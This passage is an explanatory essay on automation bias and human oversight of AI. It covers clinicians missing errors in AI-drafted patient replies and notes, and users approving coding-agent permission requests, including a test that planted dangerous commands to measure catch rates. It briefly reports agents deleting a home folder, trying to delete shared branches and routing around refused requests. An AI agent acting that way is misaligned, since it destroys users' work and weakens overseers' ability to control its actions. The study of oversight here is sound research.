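The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the students in the written scenarios had no joystick to handle and nothing else to watch. In the car and reactor scenarios, students also preferred doing something to doing nothing. They favoured the computer when it recommended shutting down the reactor, and favoured the gauges about as strongly when the gauges indicated a shutdown. In the flying task the aid always prompted people to act, so some of the 65% may reflect a readiness to press a button more than trust in a computer.

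### Complacency and attention

The idea of complacency developed separately, from reports of accidents in which crews had stopped checking equipment that usually worked. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh produced complacency in the laboratory in 1993. Their participants handled two flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. The difference disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task, which suggests that people had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it.

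Relying on a machine can be sensible. Someone who checks a reliable system occasionally will miss some of its failures, just as a shop that inspects one parcel in ten will miss most of the damaged ones. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers need to know how often the person checked and how often they should have checked, given the system's error rate.

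Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap because both come from giving too little attention to information that could expose a mistake. How much attention a person gives that information depends on her attitude to machines, the system's past performance and the pressure of other work. If she gives it too little, she may follow the system's wrong advice or miss a problem it failed to flag.

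When someone relies on a machine without checking it, usually nothing bad happens, because the machine is usually right. She learns that checking is unnecessary and checks less the next time. If she notices a failure, her trust drops sharply and recovers slowly. Parasuraman and Manzey found these patterns among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and simple instructions don't get rid of them.

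In their account, attention can also lapse while the eyes stay on the screen. A person can look at the right gauge, or read the right sentence, without thinking about what it means.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch found signs of this in 2012. Their paper, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, shares its main title with the later luggage-screening study but describes a different task. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a computer aid diagnosed the fault, and participants could open displays of the underlying readings to check the diagnosis before accepting it. A log recorded which readings each person opened.

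Late in the task, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Some of the people who accepted it hadn't opened all the readings they needed. Others had opened every one and accepted the diagnosis even though the readings contradicted it.

Manzey and his colleagues concluded that people may follow wrong advice for three reasons. They may check too little. They may notice the contradiction and dismiss it, for instance by deciding that a sensor must be faulty. Or they may look at the contradictory reading without taking it in, which the researchers compared to a driver who looks straight at a cyclist and pulls out.

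The log is good evidence of insufficient checking, because a person can't use a reading she never opened. It is much weaker evidence for telling dismissal from inattention, because in both cases the person opened every display. Skitka's written scenarios, in which hardly anyone could have missed the conflict, are a reason to suspect inattention. But people choosing between two stated percentages may reason differently from people repairing a broken spacecraft.

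All three could happen with the kettle reply if the returns policy were in a panel beside it. The reviewer might never open the panel. She might see "14 days", remember that the software gets its figures from head office, and assume the panel is out of date. Or she might look at both numbers and approve. She has judged the machine to be the better source only if she knowingly prefers the software's figure.

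### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested reliance on a machine in a task that involved no prose. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which is used to report how suspicious a breast image looks. They chose a category for each image themselves and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to let the radiologists get used to the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

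The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Each suggested category was a single number, so the radiologists had no text to skim, and smooth writing can't explain their errors. But they may have examined the images less carefully after seeing the suggestion. Their ratings alone can't show whether they did that or examined the images properly and then let the suggestion outweigh what they saw.

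The figures also don't fit a policy of accepting every suggestion, which would have produced scores of 100% with right suggestions and 0% with wrong ones. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time with a right suggestion and wrong about 80% of the time with a wrong one. They could have produced both figures by following the suggestion four times in five, whether or not it was correct. Some of their wrong answers may have differed from the suggested category, however, so they may have followed wrong suggestions less often than that. The most experienced radiologists must have been better at telling good suggestions from bad.

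Dratsch and colleagues compared how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so the 60-point fall combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. It doesn't measure how much worse the radiologists did with bad advice than they would have done alone. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns that the evidence of such harm comes from single studies or studies with design limits, and can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

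Results from real screening with an accurate system are much more encouraging. Sánchez describes a Swedish randomised trial with nearly 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Relying on a machine can be the right decision, so any definition of over-reliance needs a way to identify when it is the wrong one.

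### When is it worth reading a draft?

Suppose 0.5% of the shop's drafts are faulty, reading catches 80% of the faults, and each fault that gets out costs $500. The expected value of reading one draft is

0.005 × 0.80 × $500 = $2.

If the reviewer's time costs $120 an hour and she needs a minute per draft, reading it also costs $2, so the shop neither gains nor loses by having her read when 0.5% of drafts are faulty. Approving drafts unread is cheaper below that rate, and reading them is cheaper above it.

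A reviewer who works this out and stops reading is relying on the software deliberately. Whether she is over-relying depends on how accurately she has estimated the fault rate. If she believes 0.2% of drafts are faulty, reading is worth only 80 cents a draft to her, so she approves all 300 in the queue unread. If her estimate is right, her decision is sound, even though an average of 0.6 faulty drafts will get out and one may embarrass her.

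If the true figure is 3%, reading is worth $12 a draft. Five hours of reading would cost $600 and prevent about 7.2 faults, saving $3,600, so her mistaken estimate has cost the shop $3,000 on one queue. She has over-relied on the software even though she followed the same rule as before.

| Share of drafts faulty | Value of reading one | Cost of reading one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.80 | $2 | Approve unread |
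| 0.5% | $2 | $2 | Either |
| 3% | $12 | $2 | Read |

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and it may be too high when faults are rare, because people then tend to demand more evidence before rejecting anything. A catch rate of 40% would halve the value of reading and double the error rate at which reading becomes worthwhile.

A reviewer who approves everything unread also stops learning whether her estimate is right. To check it, she could read 100 randomly chosen drafts, which would cost $200. If 3% of drafts are faulty, she has about a 91% chance of catching at least one fault. If 0.2% are faulty, the chance is about 15%. If she finds several faults, she should stop approving drafts unread, but finding none wouldn't prove that the software is reliable.

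The decision also depends on who would lose the $500. If the customer bears $450 of it and the shop $50, then at an error rate of 0.5%, reading a draft is worth only 20 cents to the shop. Even with a perfect estimate of the software's reliability, the shop could stop reading and leave its customers worse off.

### What if checking were cheaper?

If people calculate whether checking is worth the effort, they should check more when it takes less effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

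Earlier studies had often found that people follow wrong advice just as much when an AI explains itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that many explanations took too much effort to check. Tracing the route through a difficult maze yourself takes a while, but if the AI highlights its route, you can quickly see whether the line runs through a wall. Such explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard. They helped less when the explanation was hard to follow or the maze was easy to solve without it. People also relied on the AI less when they could earn more by being right.

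These results suggest that people were at least partly choosing how much effort to make. If they had only a fixed tendency to believe computers, their reliance wouldn't have varied so neatly with the size of the maze or the payment. But a maze has a definite answer on the screen, while a reviewer may have to search for hers in a policy, an order history or another department.

Partial checks can therefore make sense even when a full reading doesn't. With 0.5% of drafts faulty, suppose a quarter of the faults are wrong return periods. Comparing the return period with the policy takes perhaps five seconds, or 17 cents of the reviewer's time. If she always spots a wrong period, the check saves about 62 cents a draft.

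*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion article, applies similar reasoning to government offices. An official who faces time pressure and productivity targets may find it reasonable to accept what the system recommends, because questioning it takes time and brings her little benefit. She is then responding to how her manager measures her work, though her behaviour may look like a failure of attention.

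Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave think that some people go further, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They call this cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with a correct chatbot than with no chatbot, and 15 points lower with an incorrect one. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, even after errors.

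Much of this could be ordinary deliberate reliance. The participants didn't know that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot, and people who have found such tools good at puzzles have some reason to accept their answers. Shaw and Nave also offered payment and feedback for each puzzle, and wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. That doesn't rule out deliberate reliance, because someone who thinks the chatbot is better at puzzles than she is should follow it more closely when money is at stake.

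The extra confidence is harder to explain as a calculated decision. A reviewer who consciously approves a draft without reading it should know that she hasn't checked it. If she feels that she has checked it, she may see no reason to check the next one.

### When the procedure does the relying

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, investigated how the US health insurer Cigna turned down some claims. The company used a system called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for that test or procedure. If the two didn't match, a company doctor had to sign the denial. According to ProPublica, the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

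At that speed, the 300,000 decisions took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending even one minute on each would have taken 5,000.

Cigna disputed the report. It said PXDX was a simple code-matching tool that didn't use AI and that sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews didn't stop anyone from getting care, because they happened after treatment. Patients could still have to pay for that treatment themselves.

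Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California that July. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge was deciding whether the claims were legally sufficient, not whether the allegations were true.

If ProPublica's account is right, saying that the doctors skimmed would be misleading, because they had no patient files in front of them. A doctor who wanted to read each file would have had to work against the procedure. Cigna had already decided how far to rely on the matching system when it designed the batch screen and chose what to put on the list, so training the doctors to read carefully would have done little.

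Whether Cigna over-relied on the system depends on how many denials were wrong and how much harm they did, including to patients. The reported speed doesn't settle that. The number of successful appeals would be a poor guide to how many denials were wrong, because many people pay a modest bill instead of contesting it. ProPublica cited a document in which the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

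### Telling skimming from reliance

Researchers could use several tests to find out why a reviewer approved a draft. The table lists each test's expected results for a reviewer who skims out of habit or lack of time and for one who has decided to trust the drafting software.

| Test | Reviewer who skims | Reviewer who relies on the software | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that a person wrote the same draft | Reads no more than before | Reads more, unless she trusts that person equally | On editing and truth ratings, but apparently not on catch rates in a queue |
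| Disclose how accurate the software is | Changes little | Reads more if it is worse than she thought | Yes, in Skitka's written scenarios |
| Raise the cost of a missed fault | Changes little if she has no time to read | Reads more if she thinks she can improve on the software | Yes, with mazes and puzzles |
| Ask what the draft said | Knows the gist and few details | Knows nothing if she didn't open it | Yes, for skimmed articles |
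| Record review time | Short whoever wrote the draft | Short only for the software's drafts | Yes, in Utah, for human-written requests |
| Ask why she approved it | "It looked fine" | States a rule, such as "I don't check returns" | Yes, with pilots, whose accounts were unreliable |

None of these is enough alone. Review time is short for both reviewers, so it helps only when researchers compare drafts with different stated authors. Recall can show that a reviewer noticed the 30 days and approved them anyway, but it can't distinguish someone who forgot a detail from someone who never saw it. Higher stakes may also make a skimmer slow down if she has time.

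Asking a reviewer for her reasons is the easiest test and perhaps the least trustworthy. The pilots said that one message wouldn't be enough for them to shut down an engine, but they shut it down anyway and then remembered evidence that hadn't existed. A reviewer who wants to look careful has even more reason to say that she read the draft. A better test would be to ask her before the shift which drafts she plans to read, and then compare her answer with what she does.

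The most direct test for reliance on a machine is to change the stated author. Hazra et al. and Zhang et al. both varied what people knew about a text's source, but their participants were polishing abstracts or judging unfamiliar facts, and had no reference document, such as a returns policy, to check the text against. A closer test would give reviewers identical drafts with planted errors and equal time, and tell half of them that a colleague wrote the drafts and the other half that software did. If both groups caught 40% of the errors, trust in the machine probably wouldn't explain the misses. If reviewers caught 60% under the colleague's name and 30% under the software's, the label would account for the 30-point gap, but not for the 40% of errors that reviewers missed under the colleague's name.

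Researchers could then tell some reviewers in each group how often the stated author makes mistakes. If reviewers who learned of a high error rate caught as few errors as before, overestimating the author's reliability would not explain why they missed the rest.

### Can trust turn into skimming?

A sceptic could object that real reviewers don't fall neatly into two groups, because deliberate reliance can turn into skimming. The shop's reviewer might read every draft in her first month with the new software, find almost nothing wrong, and decide to read only the difficult ones. Six months later, she might approve each draft as soon as it appears, no longer thinking about that decision.

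Parasuraman and Manzey's account supports this objection because they describe each uneventful approval as making the next check less likely. Spatola describes a similar pattern in his own research. People who got direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time, and when it later gave them wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

Long reliance may also leave people less able to check when they try. Sánchez reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have changed in the meantime. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing AI systems wears down the skills that oversight requires. The possible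 effects they list include cognitive surrender, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance.

The objection is probably right about how many reviewers stop reading, but researchers may still be able to tell a habit from a decision. In the app-store experiment, students whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected more of the risky apps than students who always saw the same design. The apps were equally trustworthy in both groups, so a student who had deliberately decided to trust them would have had no reason to care what the warning looked like.

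## Do clinicians catch errors in replies drafted by AI?

Many American patients can write to their doctors through an online portal. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A language model drafts a reply, and a clinician sends it, edits it or writes her own. Her job is like the shop reviewer's, but a bad reply can leave a patient at home with a medical emergency.

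In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues used a simulation to test how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed drafts answering 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. The average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four.

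### The four faulty drafts

One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, according to a digest by epocrates. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of them, or seven to nine, sent each faulty draft unchanged. So at least four physicians per faulty draft changed something, and had presumably read some of the text, but still didn't fix the error. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has checked a draft, since she may have reworded only the greeting.

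Biro and colleagues measured whether physicians left the errors in the replies they sent. That doesn't show how the physicians missed them, and the four errors probably got through in different ways. A physician who leaves a medicine's name misspelled probably didn't look closely at the word, unless she saw the mistake and thought it harmless. But she could read the vaccination advice carefully and approve it because her own knowledge was out of date. She could also read every word about the sick child and agree that it sounded like a stomach virus.

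The experiment gives little reason to think that omissions were harder to catch than false statements. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed that a draft had left out ketoacidosis, the urgent diagnosis. That was the most for any error, but 13 missed even the error that was caught most often. A difference of two people could easily be chance. There were also only two errors of each kind, and they differed in many other ways.

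Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That may have contributed, but 22% of the drafts were faulty, far more than the shop's 3%, and there were only 18 messages to review. In the visual-search experiments, people missed only 30% of targets even when just 1% of pictures contained one. Rarity alone is therefore unlikely to explain why physicians missed two-thirds of the errors. The researchers also mention automation bias, burnout and a tendency to accept a plausible diagnosis, and the drafts' smooth wording may have made errors easier to miss. The experiment can't separate the effects of these possible causes.

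### Did the physicians trust the drafts too much?

After the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 95% that they were helpful. Fewer agreed that they were safe to use (75%) or accurate (70%), so at least four physicians called the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate.

Missing the errors could have led the physicians to trust the AI, so their trust doesn't show why they missed them. They gave their opinions afterwards, when a physician who had noticed nothing wrong would think she had just handled 18 good drafts. The researchers could have asked for opinions beforehand and checked whether the more trusting physicians missed more errors, but with 18 of the 20 in agreement, they would have had almost nobody to compare them with.

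All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment also can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without one. If 14 of another 20 physicians, writing their own replies, had also failed to suspect ketoacidosis, the draft would have made little difference, and the hospital would need to help its doctors recognise the condition in a written message. If only three had failed to suspect it, the draft would have caused most of the misses.

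A comparison group without drafts would be just as useful for the blood clot and the vaccination advice, but less useful for the misspelled medicine, because clinicians writing from scratch have no existing typo to catch. For that error, a better comparison would be to show clinicians the same draft under a colleague's name.

Some evidence suggests that drafts change what doctors write. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which six radiation oncologists answered messages from hypothetical cancer patients. Their replies were longer and more consistent with one another when they had drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4. About 7% of the drafts themselves posed a risk of severe harm or death. Greater consistency is welcome when the draft is right, but it could also mean several doctors repeat the same mistake.

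### Most drafts go unused in real clinics

In early hospital trials, clinicians used no more than about 20% of AI-drafted replies on average. If they had approved drafts automatically, they would have used nearly all of them and changed very little. The figure comes from seven of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, which took place in live record systems. All seven used GPT-4, a 2023 model that much stronger ones have since replaced.

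In one of these trials, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts at first and 35.8% in a later period, after nurses had joined. They used only 2.6% with little or no editing. If that 2.6% is a share of all the drafts, it is about one in seven of the drafts they used in the first period.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent between March and June 2024. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 529 cases, or 58%, which is much higher than the American figures. But in 302 of these, less than 10% of the draft's wording matched the reply they sent, and some may have opened the draft by accident. Clinicians kept a meaningful amount of the draft in 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, which is closer to the American figures.

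The hospital's software also recorded how long clinicians took. The table gives medians, so the two stages don't add up to the total.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Time before starting | Writing time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| AI draft, under 10% match | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| AI draft, at least 10% match | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

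Clinicians who kept a meaningful amount of the draft wrote for 14 seconds less than those who started with a blank page, but took 19 seconds longer to begin. The four-second difference in total time could be due to chance. These drafts had a median length of 53 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at 238 words a minute, so the extra time before starting was long enough to read the draft once. That doesn't prove that clinicians read it, especially as they chose which messages to answer from a draft.

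A New York study did find a small time saving. Soumik Mandal and colleagues followed 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024 for *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

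Staff saw about four unused drafts for every one they used, so spending six seconds on each unused draft would cancel the 24 seconds saved. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that staff never replied to. The researchers estimated that reading a draft along with the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone (TechTarget, *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*). Staff may therefore have saved time by ignoring most drafts.

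### Does low use mean that clinicians check carefully?

These trials are good evidence that clinicians don't approve whatever the software offers, but much weaker evidence that they catch errors in the drafts they use. A clinician might reject four drafts because they are too long, then send the fifth unread because it looks like something she would write. The usage figures would not show whether she missed an error in it.

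The design of the software matters too. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians could start with a blank page as easily as with the draft, and the system didn't let them send a draft immediately. In the shop's queue, approving is the easiest option. The task of Biro's physicians was more like the shop reviewer's, because they were given drafts to review and edit.

Acceptance was also high in a simulation where the physicians' only job was to review the AI's work. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system called g-AMIE conducted the first consultation and drafted a message to the patient for a physician to approve. The physicians accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They often edited the system's notes, mainly to shorten them, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality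 of care between the unedited and edited notes. The high acceptance rate may have been justified if few messages were faulty.

Clinicians can edit a draft heavily to suit their taste as much as to fix errors. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large academic hospital. The clinicians wrote all the replies themselves between 2020 and 2024. The researchers trained models on nearly all the conversations, then tested AI drafts on much smaller sets of messages.

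The researchers set out to measure how much a clinician would have to change an AI draft to get the reply she wanted. They used a language model to match sentences in each draft with sentences in a clinician's reply that had the same content. Content found only in the draft counted as a deletion, and content found only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition. They combined the two into a score from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the share of editing work saved.

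The best commercial model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, scored 0.26. About 20% of the content in its drafts matched the clinicians' replies, and the drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians had written. Human replies scored only 0.24 when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Drafts from a more accurate model might still need heavy editing, because clinicians disagree about what a good reply should contain.

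AI drafts differ from clinicians' replies in substance as well as style. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in only 2% of their drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on a reflux medicine who complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could agree with everything in the AI's draft and still send a dangerously incomplete reply, because the draft left out the question about pregnancy.

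Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much of each draft clinicians would need to change, but didn't observe anyone editing. A clinician who might rewrite three-quarters of a draft when they have time might accept the same draft as it is at the end of a long day. To learn how much clinicians actually change, researchers would need to watch them edit these drafts under normal time pressure. That test will still be needed as models improve, because clinicians may check less when faulty drafts are rarer.

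Later reviews haven't overturned the early findings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live trials, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. But those trials mostly used GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to how often clinicians would use or edit drafts from a 2026 model.

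### Do doctors catch more errors in visit notes?

AI also drafts doctors' notes on patient visits. An AI scribe records the conversation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. The doctor then reviews and signs the note. She has an advantage over someone answering a portal message because she took part in the conversation.

Human review can catch many errors. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes produced by speech-recognition software, in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the paper doesn't say whether doctors or professional transcribers reviewed the notes, and speech-recognition errors are often easy to spot. For example, *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg",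 the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart medicine nebivolol into a Dutch sentence meaning that the patient reported no fun.

Language models make errors that look more normal. In one evaluation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes contained invented information, and the notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The researchers judged that 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Omissions were more common overall, but by these figures serious inventions and serious omissions were about equally common, each at roughly 0.6% of sentences.

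In a 2024 pilot at UC Davis Health, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that they found omissions in 18% of the rated notes and invented content in 11.5%. The scribe wrote in one note that a patient had diabetes when she didn't, and in another it told a patient to start taking aspirin that nobody had prescribed. These percentages include only errors the physicians noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

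Physicians signed nearly 15% of the pilot's notes without changing a word. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) cites this figure and warns that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is mostly accurate. That may be true, but the 15% doesn't show it. By the physicians' own ratings, at least 60% of the notes had no errors and so needed no correction. The physicians seem to have edited many of these notes anyway.

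*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mostly deleted, combined and reorganised text in AI-drafted notes, and that they varied widely in how much they edited. But clinicians also correct facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 visits and found that 40% of the edits concerned orders such as tests and procedures, 27.3% concerned prescriptions, and only 7.2% concerned language style.

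### Why omissions survive review

Recent AI scribes still leave things out. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three scribes already in use, gives several examples. In one consultation, the clinician, who was prescribing a drug, asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note omitted the allergy status. In another, the clinician told the patient that the working diagnosis was gastroenteritis, but the note contained no diagnosis.

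The same study describes a clinician who proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed her mind and chose a wrist brace. The note recorded that she had applied the thumb splint. A doctor reading that note can compare "thumb" with what she remembers doing. If the note leaves out the allergy, nothing on the page reminds her of it. She has to recall the conversation to notice the omission, which is harder if she has seen five more patients since.

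An expert told The Hospitalist that omissions are harder to spot than invented facts because the surrounding text "still reads coherently". For example, a note about a sore throat can describe the symptoms, examination and prescription in the right order without mentioning the patient's penicillin allergy, and a clinician who reads it slowly might still miss the omission.

Omissions seem to be a bigger problem in notes than in Biro's experiment, perhaps because a doctor reviewing a note often has only her memory to compare it with. A physician answering a portal message can check whether the draft deals with each symptom the patient described. Even with the child's symptoms in writing, though, Biro's physicians missed the ketoacidosis because they didn't recognise what the symptoms meant.

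A transcript next to the note would let the doctor check the note against what was said, although reading it would use some of the time the scribe saved. The transcript would also reveal only some omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates facts that the software dropped from facts that were never in the recording. If a doctor notices that a patient's leg is swollen but doesn't say so aloud, the swelling won't be in the transcript, so checking the note against it won't reveal the omission.

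## Do people check what AI agents ask them to approve?

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and uses each result to choose its next step. Coding agents, which write and test software, often ask the user for permission before taking an action. If the user approves a faulty command, she may lose her files at once, while a doctor who approves a faulty reply may still have time to send a correction.

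Users approve a coding agent's actions separately from the code it writes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, notes that an action may have effects that never appear in the code. An agent could send a password to an outside server while fixing a bug, and a colleague who later read every line of the fix would see nothing wrong.

### What does a permission request show?

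Most permission requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That tells users less than a written plan or a before-and-after view of a file would, and they have to work out what the command will do.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex requested permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. The script would change a single word, but the user had to work through dense code to see that.

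A dangerous request can look much simpler. The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains, and the request doesn't show them. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a command, that character normally stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder instead. Quotation marks around the character would have prevented this. Someone could read every character of such a command and see nothing odd, as with the wrong digit in the rent notice.

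Even a user who understands the command has to compare it with what she asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its coding agent, describes a case adapted from the company's log of its agents' mistakes. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. She could catch that mistake only by noticing which copies the command would delete and remembering what she had meant.

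### Why do users approve 97% of requests but reject 39% of plans?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company's earlier post reported 93%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Neither post explains the change. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer objectionable requests.

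Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes the contrast with individual requests as a sign that many people approve those requests reflexively. The rejections are also some evidence that users don't trust Claude blindly, since people who did would accept its plans too.

But users often reject a plan because of a preference. A user may want a different design, or may have thought of something she forgot to mention. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. Once she has accepted a plan, she has less reason to refuse the commands that follow, because most of them are steps she has already agreed to.

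Most requests are also harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. As with the shop's drafts, a 97% approval rate could result from careful reading or from no reading at all.

The difference between 3% and 39% may also partly reflect how well users understand each format. People can argue with a plan in ordinary language, but many would struggle to say what is wrong with a line of code.

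The 97% also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a request. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

People who turn off approval requests aren't necessarily being careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than newer users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching its progress instead of judging each command, although someone who watches may step in too late to stop a deletion.

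*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on software practitioners' accounts of how they make permission decisions, argues that people may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so repeated approval shouldn't count as evidence of growing trust. Refusing can also seem futile. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

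### One dangerous command per session

To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked with the agent in a dedicated test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

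Testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check reached different results, and the other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
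| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The sample is large enough that little of this gap could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' catch rate is roughly 12% to 16%.

Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Some commands were probably harder than others for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

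Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result is weak evidence about individuals. One tester in seven may have read every request carefully while the rest read none, or every tester may have read about one request in seven. An organisation would respond differently in each case, and telling them apart would require planting several commands per person, spread out so that they stayed rare.

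### Did the testers get tired?

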